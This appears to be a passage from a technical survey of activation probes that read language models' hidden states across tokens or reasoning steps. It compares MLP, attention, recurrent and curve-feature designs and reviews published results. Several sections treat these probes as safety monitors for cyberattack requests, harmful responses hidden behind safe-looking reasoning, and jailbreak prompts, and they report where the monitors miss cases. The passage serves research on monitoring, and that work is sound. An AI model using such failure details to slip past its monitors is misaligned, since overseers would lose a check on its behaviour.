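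Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 examples for 1,000 updates and saw "zero or mild overfitting" on validation data. Most of their nonlinear probes pass each token through a two-layer MLP of width 100, so a small dataset doesn't necessarily rule out a hidden layer. An MLP might still learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden states, and validation data can't rule this out. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) addresses this by subtracting the accuracy the same probe reaches on random labels from its accuracy on the real ones.

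An MLP's results also depend on the random seed. Its loss can have many minima, unlike that of a regularised linear probe, and the random starting weights influence which one training reaches. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, the widest MLP on all layers of the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 77.8% on MATH-500, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points over three seeds.

One remedy is to train each design from many seeds and keep the probe with the lowest validation loss. Kramár and colleagues did this with 100 seeds per design, which reduced the weighted test error by 0.008 on average across designs compared with a median seed. The gap between the mean-pooled linear probe and the best design was nearly 0.04. They conclude that choosing the design deserves more effort than choosing the seed. Their best designs also use attention or a maximum over tokens, so the gap doesn't measure the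 benefit of an MLP alone.

On public datasets, Kramár and colleagues report that the best design beat their linear probe by 0.109 in AUROC, about ten times the 0.011 gained by picking the best seed. But this linear probe was badly trained. Its median AUROC was 0.814, while ordinary logistic regression reached 0.944, and they attribute the shortfall to training settings tuned for much larger probes. Designs found by an automated search beat logistic regression by an average of 0.031, only about three times the effect of the seed.

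MLPs sometimes vary less across seeds than linear probes. On ToxicChat, the macro-F1 of Liu and colleagues' mean-pooled MLPs had a standard deviation of at most 0.3 points over three seeds, compared with up to 2.0 points for their linear probes. For a linear probe, a spread that large suggests that training had not fully reached the minimum of the loss.

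## The case for attention over the steps

A hidden layer changes how a probe processes each state, but the designer still has to choose in advance how to pool the steps. The best pooling rule varies by task. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, averaging helped with high-stakes conversations but hurt with sycophancy. The best rule can also vary between inputs for the same task. One user may ask for malware in the first sentence, and another in the last line of a long program. Averaging dilutes both requests, and a probe that uses only the last step may miss the first. Taking the maximum can catch both, but it also allows a single stray token to determine the result.

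An attention probe computes its step weights from the hidden states, so the weights change with the input. This should help if the evidence is in a few steps whose positions vary, and if the hidden states at those steps share a feature that a small probe can detect.

The last state of an autoregressive model draws on all the earlier text, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that each state holds this context only in compressed and filtered form, so pooling recovers information that no single position retains. A similar argument applies to image models, which represent a picture as many small patches. In *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue that a linear probe can understate what a model has learned if training shaped the patch representations rather than a summary of the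 whole image. Their lightweight attention probe consistently beat linear probes.

### Additive attention

Liu and colleagues use additive attention to weigh the 32 denoising passes of a diffusion model. After rescaling each state with layer normalisation, their probe works in four stages:

1. It gives each pass a score, u_s = v · tanh(W h_s). The matrix W has 128 rows, so W h_s contains 128 weighted sums of the state's entries. The function tanh squeezes each sum into the range from −1 to 1, and the vector v combines them.
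2. A softmax turns the scores into weights, α_s = exp(u_s) / Σ exp(u_t), where the sum runs over all passes t. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. The probe averages the states with these weights: c = Σ α_s h_s.
4. A two-layer MLP with 256 hidden units turns c into the logit.

The derivative of the logit with respect to a score shows how the probe can learn these weights from whole-trajectory labels alone:

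∂z/∂u_s = α_s · g · (h_s − c)

Here g is the gradient of the logit with respect to c. If the label is "yes", training raises the score of any pass whose state would push the logit higher than the current average does. Because of the factor α_s, training barely changes the score of a pass with almost no weight. A probe that puts most of its weight on the wrong passes early in training may therefore be slow to shift it to others.

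The tanh allows moderate states to score higher than extreme ones. For a state with a single entry h, two rows of W can produce the score tanh(2h) − tanh(h), which peaks near h = 0.55 and falls towards zero as h grows. Without the tanh, the score would be a weighted sum, which can only rise or fall steadily along one direction.

With D = 4,096, this probe has 1.59 million parameters, about a third of them in W and nearly all the rest in the MLP. Liu and colleagues' formulas give about 36 million arithmetic operations per prompt, 16 times as many as for an MLP on the mean state. Most of these operations score the 32 passes. The total is still less than a millionth of the computation an eight-billion-parameter model needs to run 32 passes over 128 positions.

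### Dot-product attention with several heads

Most attention probes for autoregressive models use a simpler score. Each head m has a query vector q_m, which determines where it looks, and a value vector v_m, which determines what it reads there. EleutherAI's version also has a position bias r_m, a single number per head:

a_m,s = exp(q_m · h_s + r_m s) / Σ exp(q_m · h_t + r_m t)

z = Σ_m Σ_s a_m,s (v_m · h_s)

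The first line gives the weight of step s in head m. The second averages the values within each head and adds up the heads. Inside a language model, every token has its own query and attends to every earlier token, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the text's length. A probe has one fixed query per head and computes one score per step, so its computation grows linearly with the length.

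A head has 2D + 1 parameters. With D = 4,096, eight heads have about 65,500 parameters, 4% as many as Liu and colleagues' probe. Kramár and colleagues make their version larger by passing each state through an MLP before computing scores and values.

A single head can reproduce the simpler pooling rules:

- **Mean:** if the query and the position bias are zero, every step has the weight 1/S, and the probe is a mean-pooled linear probe.
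- **Last step:** a large positive position bias moves all the weight to the final step, and a large negative one moves it to the first. The bias need not be extreme. With a zero query and r = 3, the last step of a long sequence already has 95% of the weight.
- **Maximum:** if the query is a large multiple of the value vector, nearly all the weight goes to the step with the highest value.

EleutherAI sets the query to zero before training, so the probe starts by weighting steps by position alone. *ReLope* (2026), which predicts whether a model that reads images and text will answer correctly, similarly starts with a query close to zero, so that training begins near the mean over steps and moves away from it only where this reduces the loss. This starting point also prevents steps from beginning with almost no weight.

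### Attention on the five trajectories

With one head, a query and a value of 1 and no position bias, the weights for trajectory C (0, 0, 4, 0) are:

| Step | State | exp(state) | Weight | Weight × state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.948 | 3.79 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.017 | 0 |

Attention gives the burst 95% of the weight, compared with 25% under a mean. The logits are 0 for A, 1 for B, 3.79 for C and D, and 2 for E. Subtracting 3 from each leaves only C and D positive, so the probe can separate a burst from a weak, steady signal with the same mean. C and D are still tied because this probe ignores order, and a position bias can break the tie only by favouring early or late steps.

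The same probe cannot separate B from both A and E. All the states in a flat trajectory are equal, so the attention weights make no difference and each head returns v_m · h. Dot-product attention is therefore a linear probe on flat trajectories, however many heads it has, and it needs an MLP to pick out B, the middle case. Applying the earlier function ReLU(m) − 2 · ReLU(m − 1) to the attention-weighted averages gives 1 for B, 0 for A and E, and −1.79 for C and D.

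One head alone cannot recognise bursts in general, because a trajectory with a 4 at every step would have a logit of 4, higher than C's. A second head with a query of 0 and a value of −1 can correct for this by subtracting the mean. The two heads then sum to 0 for every flat trajectory and to 2.79 for C and D.

### Running the probe during generation

Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe needs to store only two numbers per head to update its output with each new token. It doesn't have to recompute every weight, even though the softmax divides by a sum over all steps.

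Let u_n be the score of step n and x_n its value, v · h_n. After n steps, the head has the sum of exponentials Z_n and the weighted average A_n:

Z_n = Σ exp(u_j)

A_n = Σ exp(u_j) x_j / Z_n

The numerator of A_n equals Z_n A_n, so the probe can recover it without the earlier states. When the next step arrives, each sum gains one term:

Z_(n+1) = Z_n + exp(u_(n+1))

A_(n+1) = (Z_n A_n + exp(u_(n+1)) x_(n+1)) / Z_(n+1)

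Now let β = exp(u_(n+1)) / Z_(n+1), the weight of the new step. Then Z_n / Z_(n+1) = 1 − β, and the update becomes

A_(n+1) = A_n + β (x_(n+1) − A_n)

At each step, the average moves a fraction β of the way towards the new value. On trajectory C, the average stays at 0 for the first two steps. At the third, β is 0.965 and the average rises to 3.86. At the fourth, β is 0.017 and the average falls to 3.79, which matches the earlier result.

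Exponentials of large scores can exceed what a computer can store: in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, exp(u) overflows when u is above about 88. The probe therefore stores the logarithm ℓ_n = ln Z_n and updates it by

ℓ_(n+1) = M + ln(exp(ℓ_n − M) + exp(u_(n+1) − M))

where M is the larger of ℓ_n and u_(n+1). Neither exponent is then above zero. The new weight is β = exp(u_(n+1) − ℓ_(n+1)).

An eight-head probe stores only sixteen numbers, however long the text, and can discard each hidden state after use. It also updates its logit after every token. The method depends on a fixed query, and Kramár and colleagues note that it does not extend to probes with several layers of attention. It works for additive attention, but the MLP there comes after the averaging, so the probe has to keep a 4,096-entry running average of the hidden states and run the MLP for each prediction.

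### Where the design comes from

Attention pooling is much older than its use in probes. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced additive attention for machine translation in 2014, and within two years other researchers used it to pool words into sentences and sentences into documents for classification.

EleutherAI's Shabalin and Belrose know of no earlier attention probe on a language model's hidden states than the single-head one by Kantamneni and colleagues. It was a minor part of their work on sparse autoencoders, and the autoencoder-based probes won less often once it was added to the baselines. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, then compared it with other ways of pooling. Shabalin and Belrose added multiple heads and the position bias later in 2025. The single-head version is still used, for example in *Activation Probes Are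 Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* and by Bajwa and Poesio, who train it from three random seeds and average the scores.

### Comparisons with fixed pooling

McKenzie and colleagues tested six ways of pooling in probes for recognising high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, red-teaming prompts and dialogues with tool use. In the table, w, q and v are learned vectors.

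| Method | Logit |
|---|---|
| Mean | average of w · h_s |
| Maximum | highest w · h_s |
| Last token | w · h_S |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average of w · h_s over 40 consecutive tokens |
| Softmax | average of w · h_s, weighted by softmax(w · h_s / 5) |
| Attention | average of v · h_s, weighted by softmax(q · h_s) |

The softmax probe is an attention probe whose query is tied to its value vector, so it must give the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Dividing the scores by 5 spreads the weight more evenly. On trajectory C with w = 1, the burst would then have 43% of the weight.

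Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but its lead over softmax and the mean was small. On the test data, softmax scored slightly higher than attention. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. The maximum and the rolling means came close to the best probes only on a set of medical dialogues, where McKenzie and colleagues suspect that specific words indicate the stakes.

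McKenzie and colleagues explain the ranking by arguing that judging the stakes often requires context from the whole conversation, and that only the mean, softmax and attention probes use every token. If they are right, this task is a poor one for showing the advantage of attention, because a plain average works well when the evidence is spread over the whole text. The small lead may also depend on the optimiser, since they trained every probe with AdamW, which was the weaker choice for mean-pooled probes in EleutherAI's tests.

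The ranking also depended on the amount of training data. The mean-pooled probe did best with few examples, and the attention and softmax probes did better only beyond a certain amount. An attention probe has to learn how much weight to give each step as well as what information to extract from the hidden states.

The attention and softmax probes performed about as well as fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute. The probes did worse than the language models when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%.

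EleutherAI's results depend on the number of heads. The eight-head probes' lead over mean pooling, mentioned earlier, was on MOSAIC, a collection of datasets that includes jailbreak prompts, news articles and short biographies. On the same collection, one-head probes had mixed results even against mean-pooled probes trained with the weaker optimiser. Adding a second head helped about as much as going from two heads to eight.

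On the other collection, Neurons In A Haystack, the last token works better than the mean. Even one attention head beat the mean there, but eight heads were not clearly better than the last token, and their results were noisy. An attention probe can represent any last-token probe, so the problem must lie in training. The attention probes were trained for 500 updates with AdamW, while the last-token probes got 2,000 updates with LBFGS. The attention probes' extra parameters may also have caused some overfitting.

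Shabalin and Belrose conclude that attention probes mostly perform about as well as probes on the mean or the last token, whichever works better on a given dataset. That is still useful to a designer who doesn't know in advance which will work better, although trying both and comparing them on validation data takes little effort.

The learned weights can also show what a probe relies on. On the biographies, the single-head probe attended to gender-related words. With more heads, the weights became more evenly spread, which makes them harder to interpret. A step with a high weight can also have little effect on the prediction, because each step contributes its weight times its value.

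The larger gains that Kramár and colleagues report are harder to attribute to attention. On public datasets, their ten-head probe had a median AUROC across seeds of 0.94 on questions of everyday morality, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression. The scores were 0.99 and 0.95 on deontological ethics, and both probes scored 0.98 on whether a news story is about politics. But the logistic regression, taken from Kantamneni and colleagues, uses only the last token, while the attention probe uses every token and passes each through an MLP. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the MLP may explain why their probe beat earlier results on the morality questions.

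In the main experiment, on requests for help with cyberattacks, the attention probe missed 10.0% of short attack prompts, compared with 13.7% for a mean-pooled linear probe. It also falsely flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 1.05% for the linear probe. The MLP is again part of the difference, and the training settings may be too. On very long prompts, the attention probe missed most attacks because ordinary tokens took up too much of the attention weight.

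No method was consistently best across a wider set of tasks. In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues released nine tasks that involve predicting something from a chain of thought, such as whether the model is about to stop reasoning. On data unlike the training set, attention probes scored significantly above chance on average over the seven main tasks. So did a simple classifier that used only word frequencies in the text. All the probes, including the linear ones, predicted the end of reasoning with an AUROC above 0.90 on such data.

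### Predicting DeepSeek-R1's final answer

The largest reported gap between an attention probe and a linear one comes from Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*. To find out how early a reasoning model settles on an answer, they gave DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) four-option general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Redux. They trained probes to predict the model's final choice, whether or not it was correct.

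Their probe uses the single-head design of Kantamneni and colleagues, with a separate output for each option. During training, they cut each text at random points so that the probe would work on partial reasoning of any length. They tested it at every position of 528 held-out questions. They averaged its accuracy over the positions within each question and then over the questions, so a high score requires correct predictions early in the text as well as at the end.

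The attention probe reached 87.98% accuracy and the linear probe 31.85%, where guessing gives 25%. The attention probe could often predict the answer before the model began its written reasoning. Boppana and colleagues also used it to stop the model early, accepting the probe's prediction as soon as its confidence reached 95%. The model then generated 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy.

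The linear baseline did no pooling. The summary on Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* page describes it as a set of "single-token linear probes". At the 500th token, this probe reads only that token's state, while the attention probe can use all 500. The comparison therefore changes both how many states the probe can read and whether it learns to weight them. A linear probe on the average of all the states so far would separate the two effects, but Boppana and colleagues report no such probe. Their result is strong evidence against reading one arbitrary token, but it doesn't show how much of the 56-point gap a plain mean would have closed.

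The training settings add to the uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay by a search over attention probes and used the same values for the linear probe. The attention probe was very sensitive to the learning rate, scoring only 25.5% when the rate was one hundred times lower. The linear probe might have done better with its own settings, though it is hard to say by how much.

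They attribute the gap to the model not keeping its current answer in the state of every token. The state of a token in the middle of a calculation may contain little information about the answer, while the states of a few other tokens encode it clearly. The attention probe weights the tokens, then takes a weighted sum of the values in each state, just as a linear probe does. Its success therefore suggests that the answer is linearly readable at some tokens and that the difficulty is finding them.

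Results from probes at a fixed position support this reading. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last token before the chain of thought. On most of their tasks, these probes predicted the final answer of instruction-tuned models with an AUROC above 0.9. The models, tasks and metric differ from those of Boppana and colleagues, so the scores cannot be compared directly. But if a designer knows which step carries the signal, a linear probe at that step may be enough.

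## The case for reading steps in order

Most of the probes described so far treat a trajectory as an unordered collection of states, so they could not distinguish trajectory C, which has a burst at the third step, from D, which has the same burst at the second. For some questions the order seems to matter. A model that begins to comply with a harmful request and then refuses may pass through much the same states as one that refuses and then complies, but only the second model's response ends in harm.

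Order-aware probes can distinguish such cases in principle, but showing that they do better in practice is harder. When a probe on a whole trajectory beats a probe on one state, the gain may come from using several steps rather than from their order.

### The shuffling argument

Let π be any reordering of the steps, so that the shuffled trajectory has the state h_π(s) in position s. The mean doesn't change, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms:

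(1/S) Σ h_π(s) = (1/S) Σ h_s

An attention head without a position term gives each step a score u(h_s) and a value v(h_s), both of which depend only on the state itself. Its output is

Σ exp(u(h_s)) v(h_s) / Σ exp(u(h_s))

Shuffling the steps reorders the terms of the two sums without changing either total. Adding more heads, or an MLP after the pooling, doesn't change this, because the later layers receive the same input. The same argument applies to maximum pooling, majority votes and MLPs that process each step separately.

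However, shuffling moves whole states, and a state can contain information about its own position. Sun and colleagues took the hidden states just before each step marker and trained linear classifiers to identify those that preceded a given step. The classifier for Step 1 was over 99% accurate at every layer, though this is an easy case because the Step 1 marker follows the fixed closing words of the prompt. For Step 5, accuracy was between 58% and 77% at the embedding layer, depending on the version of the model, and passed 90% only after layer 6. On solutions written without a prescribed format, the classifiers reached 83% to 93% accuracy at the best layers. Classifiers trained on shuffled step numbers averaged 59%.

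An attention probe can use this information to recover some of the order. Suppose each state in C and D has a second entry containing the step number. A head that uses the second entry as its score and the first as its value gives the four steps weights of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. Its output is 0.95 for C and 0.35 for D. Shuffling the states does not change these outputs, because each step number moves with its state. A mean-pooled linear probe still cannot separate C from D, since both average 1 in the first entry and 2.5 in the second. It would need the states to have an entry that already combines information from both, such as one for "burst at a late step".

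A direct way to test whether order matters is to shuffle the steps of every trajectory, train the same probe again on the shuffled steps and compare the scores. Retraining matters because a probe trained on ordered steps could fail on shuffled ones just because they differ from its training data. If the score falls, the order of the steps contained information that the probe could not get from the states themselves. If the score stays the same, timing may still matter, but the states already encode as much of it as the probe can use.

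### Linear probes that use order

Sensitivity to order does not require a nonlinear function. A running average is enough:

y_t = 0.5 · h_t + 0.5 · y_(t−1), starting from y_0 = 0

| Trajectory | y_1 | y_2 | y_3 | y_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (0, 0, 4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| D (0, 4, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

A threshold of 0.75 on the final value separates the two. Written out, the final value is a weighted sum with fixed weights:

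y_4 = 0.5 · h_4 + 0.25 · h_3 + 0.125 · h_2 + 0.0625 · h_1

A linear probe on y_S has no more parameters than one on the mean, and it works for trajectories of any length. EleutherAI's attention probe contains it as a special case. With a query of zero and a position bias of ln 2, each step has twice the weight of the one before, which matches the weights in y_S up to a common factor. The drawback of y_S is that the designer fixes in advance how fast the weights of earlier steps decay. With a factor of 0.5, a state ten steps before the end has a weight of 0.0005.

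A more flexible linear probe joins all the states end to end and learns separate weights for each step:

z = w_1 · h_1 + w_2 · h_2 + … + w_S · h_S + b

On the small trajectories, the linear rule h_3 − h_1 − h_2 − h_4 − 1 gives 3 for C and a negative number for each of the others, so it picks out a burst at exactly the third step. B lies halfway between A and E at every step, so any linear rule gives it a logit halfway between theirs. Separating B from both therefore requires a nonlinear probe, even when the steps are read in order.

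The joined probe needs S times as many weights. For 32 denoising passes with 4,096 numbers each, that is 131,072 weights instead of 4,096, which makes overfitting more likely. It also needs the same number of steps in every trajectory. This holds for a diffusion model with a fixed number of passes but not for ordinary text. Possible remedies are to rescale each solution to a fixed number of phases, as He and colleagues do, or to use only the last few steps, which every solution has.

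### Recurrent and transformer probes

An LSTM replaces the fixed fading of the running average with fading that depends on the input. It keeps a memory m_t, a vector of K numbers, and an output a_t of the same size. At each step it computes

g_t = tanh(W_g h_t + U_g a_(t−1) + b_g)

m_t = f_t · m_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

a_t = o_t · tanh(m_t)

where the products are entry by entry. The vector g_t is the new material that the LSTM might store. The three gates f_t, i_t and o_t contain numbers between 0 and 1, and each has the same form as g_t but with its own weights and the logistic function in place of tanh. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate i_t sets how much new material enters, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the memory is visible to the next step. A weighted sum of the last output gives the logit.

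If f_t and i_t were always 0.5, the memory would be a running average of g_t. Because the gates depend on the states, the LSTM can store a burst and keep it for hundreds of steps, or erase it when a later state contradicts it. It could also learn to treat compliance after a refusal differently from compliance before one.

With D = 4,096 and K = 128, an LSTM has about 2.2 million parameters, more than Liu and colleagues' attention probe. It has to process the steps one after another, and when their order is irrelevant, it must learn from the training data to ignore that order. Liu and colleagues trained an LSTM on their denoising trajectories, which have only 32 steps.

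A probe can also read hidden states in order along another axis, such as the layers in Damirchi and colleagues' *Truth as a Trajectory*. Such a probe could succeed because of the order of the layers, which is the same for every input, so its success would not show that the order of the steps in time matters.

A small transformer can also read a sequence. Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Confidence*, trained one with 9.8 million parameters to detect wrong steps in a chain of thought. For each token, it receives the language model's attention weights on the one to three preceding tokens and the logits of the most likely next tokens. These inputs come from inside the model but are not hidden states in the sense used here. The probe passes the tokens of one reasoning step through its transformer layers, averages the results and classifies the average with a two-layer network.

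DeepSeek-R1 labelled the steps of about 32,000 solutions as right or wrong, and in a second version Qwen3-8B labelled the steps of its own solutions. Ni and colleagues compared the probe with process reward models, which are separate language models trained to grade reasoning steps. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve for finding wrong steps, on which random guessing averaged 0.278 over eight datasets. The probe trained on Qwen3-8B's own labels averaged 0.559, and the best reward model, which has seven billion parameters, averaged 0.565. The reward model scored higher on mathematics (0.514 against 0.461), but the probe scored higher on planning and general questions (0.618 against 0.595), although it was trained only on mathematics.

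These results show that a small probe can rival a large external grader, but they don't isolate the effect of order. Transformer layers are sensitive to order only if they receive position information or use a causal mask. Without either, shuffling the tokens shuffles the layers' outputs in the same way, so the average of those outputs doesn't change. The input features also carry some information about order, because they describe each token's relation to the ones before it. Ni and colleagues rank whole solutions by their lowest step score, which ignores the order of the steps. A comparison with a mean-pooled linear probe on the same features would show whether the transformer layers are needed. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests on hidden states, small transformers did worse than simpler probes.

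### Late and early signs of a wrong answer

Sun and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that correct and incorrect solutions follow different paths. On GSM8K, they measured how far the final-layer state of the instruction-tuned model moves from one step marker to the next. Between Steps 1 and 2, the average distance was almost the same for correct and incorrect solutions (170.1 and 169.8). Between the last step and the answer marker, it was 115.0 for correct solutions and 101.6 for incorrect ones.

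Sun and colleagues then trained logistic regressions to predict whether the answer would be correct. The change from Step 1 to Step 2 gave an average AUROC of 63% across layers, and adding the third step's state to the first two also gave 63%. Features from the end of the solution averaged 83% and peaked at 87%. These features combined the state before the answer marker with the last change between steps. The number of steps alone gave 65%, and the result for the late features barely changed when they balanced the data by length.

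These late features are an order-aware linear readout with steps counted from the end, since a difference between two states is a weighted sum of them. In Sun and colleagues' repeat runs over three random seeds, the final state alone reached an AUROC of 85.9% at its best layer (standard deviation 2.3 points), and the late features reached 85.3% (3.8 points). Both versions first compressed their inputs to 128 dimensions. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that correctness depends on how the model reaches its final state as well as on the state itself. The experiment shows that late states are more informative than early ones, but not that two or three late states are better than one.

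Sun and colleagues also use step numbers to correct the model while it works. They compute the average state of correct solutions at each step, and when a new solution strays too far from the average for its step, they push its state back toward that average. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems that took six steps, but hardly changed on problems with five or fewer. The method depends on order by design, but they did not compare it with one that uses the same reference state at every step.

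A probe can sometimes predict failure before the model has written anything, which is surprising if the signs of failure appear late. Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Knowing Before Saying* on three sets of mathematics problems, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. They trained a separate MLP with three hidden layers for each tenth of the solution, using the hidden state of the last token. For comparison, they trained BERT, a small language model, to make the same prediction from the text alone. The table gives the accuracies.

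| Model and dataset | BERT, before writing | Probe, before writing | Probe, halfway | Probe, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Cn-k12 | 66.2% | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Mistral 7B, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 65.1% | 80.2% |
| Mistral 7B, Olympiad | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.2% | 75.9% |
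| Mistral 7B, Cn-k12 | 65.5% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 71.4% |

For Llama on the Olympiad problems, reading the solution did not improve the probe's accuracy. For Mistral on AQuA, most of the gain came in the last tenth of the solution, where accuracy rose from 67.4% to 80.2%. Afzal and colleagues noticed that Mistral's wrong solutions often end with a statement that none of the answer options fits, so the late gain may partly reflect this wording.

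Two kinds of information may reconcile these results with those of Sun and colleagues. The prompt's hidden state can show how hard the problem is for the model, and later states can show whether this particular attempt went wrong. Afzal and colleagues' problems vary widely in difficulty, so much of a probe's accuracy could come from difficulty alone. They also cut off solutions at 512 tokens, and the Olympiad solutions averaged 402, so on those problems the probe may partly predict which solutions will be too long to finish.

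Each probe in Afzal and colleagues' study reads a single state. The study therefore shows when a state becomes informative, but gives no evidence on whether a probe should read several states or read them in order.

### The shape of the path

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, do without training and measure the geometry of the path directly. They cut a reasoning text into segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states in each, which gives a sequence g_1 to g_N for each layer. From this sequence they compute three numbers and average each over the layers:

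- **Net change:** the distance from g_1 to g_N, divided by N.
- **Cumulative change:** the sum of the distances between neighbouring segments.
- **Aligned change:** the average cosine between each update, g_n − g_(n−1), and the overall drift, g_N − g_1. It is high when the path runs straight towards its end point.

Vilas and colleagues tested three reasoning models, each with 14 billion parameters, on science questions, competition mathematics and route-planning problems, with five attempts per problem. Correct attempts had more net change (mean AUROC 71%), less cumulative change (74%) and better alignment (73%). Changes across layers gave AUROCs of 58% and 67%, and measures of the model's confidence in its answer gave between 44% and 59%. When they used the three signals to choose among several attempts, they needed up to 70% fewer tokens than a majority vote over the answers, and accuracy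 rose by an average of 2.6%.

Shuffling the segments would generally change all three signals, so they depend on order. But they are the same for a path and its reverse, because reversal negates both the drift and every update. Trajectory D is C in reverse, and both have a net change of 0 and a cumulative change of 8. The signals therefore measure how direct a path is but don't distinguish its start from its end.

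Differences in length could also explain the result. Cumulative change grows with every segment, while aligned change tends to shrink. With two segments, aligned change is exactly 1, because the only update is the whole drift. With N segments and random, unrelated updates, it would be about 1/√(N−1), or 0.25 for 17 segments. Net change has N in its denominator. If wrong attempts are longer, all three signals could move in the observed directions even if the paths were otherwise alike. Vilas and colleagues link their result to earlier findings that long, varied reasoning is less often correct. Their main comparison is with layer-based and confidence measures, which would not reveal an effect of length. It also lacks a trained probe on the average of the same states, so it cannot show that the shape of the path is more informative than its contents.

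### Features of the probe-score curve

Chrabąszcz and colleagues combine their probe for harmful responses with a description of how its score develops. At each of 12 to 14 layers, the probe passes every token's state through an MLP φ and then takes a cumulative maximum:

u_t = max of φ(h_1), …, φ(h_t), entry by entry

s_t = w · u_t + b

The probe turns the scores s_t into a probability p_t for each token by taking a weighted sum over the layers and applying the logistic function. The entries of u_t can never decrease, but p_t can, because some entries of w are negative. The whole probe has 46 to 86 million parameters, depending on the language model.

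The final value of this curve, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues call the static probe, is the maximum over all steps, so it doesn't depend on their order, but the earlier values do. If φ leaves the states unchanged, the cumulative maximum of C is 0, 0, 4, 4 and that of D is 0, 4, 4, 4, so even the average of the curve shows which burst came first.

The second stage computes 55 features of each curve and passes them to a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. The features include the mean, the last value, the slope, the largest drop from a peak, the jump between prompt and reasoning, and how often the curve crosses its own mean. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a probe on each of four safety datasets and tested every probe on all four, for seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The table groups the 112 resulting cases by the AUROC of the static probe.

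| Static probe's AUROC | Cases | Average gain from curve features | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 70% | 34 | 21.7 points | 34 |
| 70% to 80% | 29 | 6.8 points | 27 |
| 80% or above | 49 | 0.0 points | 28 |

In the last group, the curve features were significantly better in 17 cases and significantly worse in 14. They help when a probe has failed to carry over to new data, but add nothing on average when the probe works well.

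Maximum pooling ignores order, so its 20.5-point lead over the last token, mentioned earlier, shows that using many tokens works better than using one, not that order matters.

The 21.7 points are more relevant, but several things besides order could contribute to them. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the static probe on dataset examples inserted into a template, using the dataset's own labels. They trained the random forest on curves from the model's actual reasoning, labelled by how the model behaved. This second stage therefore had extra training on the exact question being tested. A forest trained on the same labels but given only each layer's final score would separate the benefit of that training from the benefit of the curve.

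Some baselines were also worse than guessing. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on the Aegis dataset, the static probe trained on WildGuardMix scored 30.7% and the curve features 80.2%. Reversing the static probe's scores would have given 69.3%, but a designer would need labelled Aegis data to know to reverse them.

Replacing the maximum with learned attention, which ignores step order, sometimes closed much of the gap with the curve features. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues made this change, the score for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on Aegis rose from 73.3% to 79.1%, compared with 81.6% for the curve features. But attention was unreliable, and on the same data the score for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 72.5% to 47.1%.

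The features that matter most for harmfulness also suggest that order plays a modest role, since they describe where the curve settles and include its last value, which is the static probe's score. Of the harmful responses whose written reasoning looks safe, which a monitor of that reasoning would miss, the curve features caught 42.1% and the static probe caught 38.4%, each with a 5% false alarm rate. The difference was not statistically significant.

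The exact choice of features seems unimportant. On Aegis, a public set of 22 general-purpose time-series features did slightly better than the hand-made features for five of the seven models and about equally well for the other two. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a one-dimensional convolutional network, which learns its own patterns from the curve, and report that it was less accurate than the hand-made features. The difference is small. In the detailed results for four models on two datasets, the hand-made features led in four of eight comparisons, and their average lead across all eight was half a point.

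### Curves on mathematics problems

In mathematics, where the task is to predict wrong answers, the most important features measure how erratic the curve is, so order matters more. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues held out one category of MATH problems at a time, the curve features beat the static probe in 38 of 49 cases, by 6.3 points on average. Only eight of the gains were significant after correction for multiple tests, seven of them for a single model.

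Transfer between datasets mostly failed. For five of the seven models, features learned on GSM8K brought no gain on MATH, and those learned on MATH did substantially worse on GSM8K than the static probe. The two Gemma models gained 24.3 and 56.6 points on GSM8K. The larger gain is possible only if the static probe scored below 44%, which is again worse than guessing. An earlier draft reached the opposite conclusion about transfer because it cross-validated on the evaluation data and kept the best of three classifiers for each case.

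Across models, the gain from curve features has a correlation of −0.93 with the static probe's score on GSM8K. The gain is the score with curve features minus the static score, so it would tend to be larger for weak static probes even if the two scores were unrelated.

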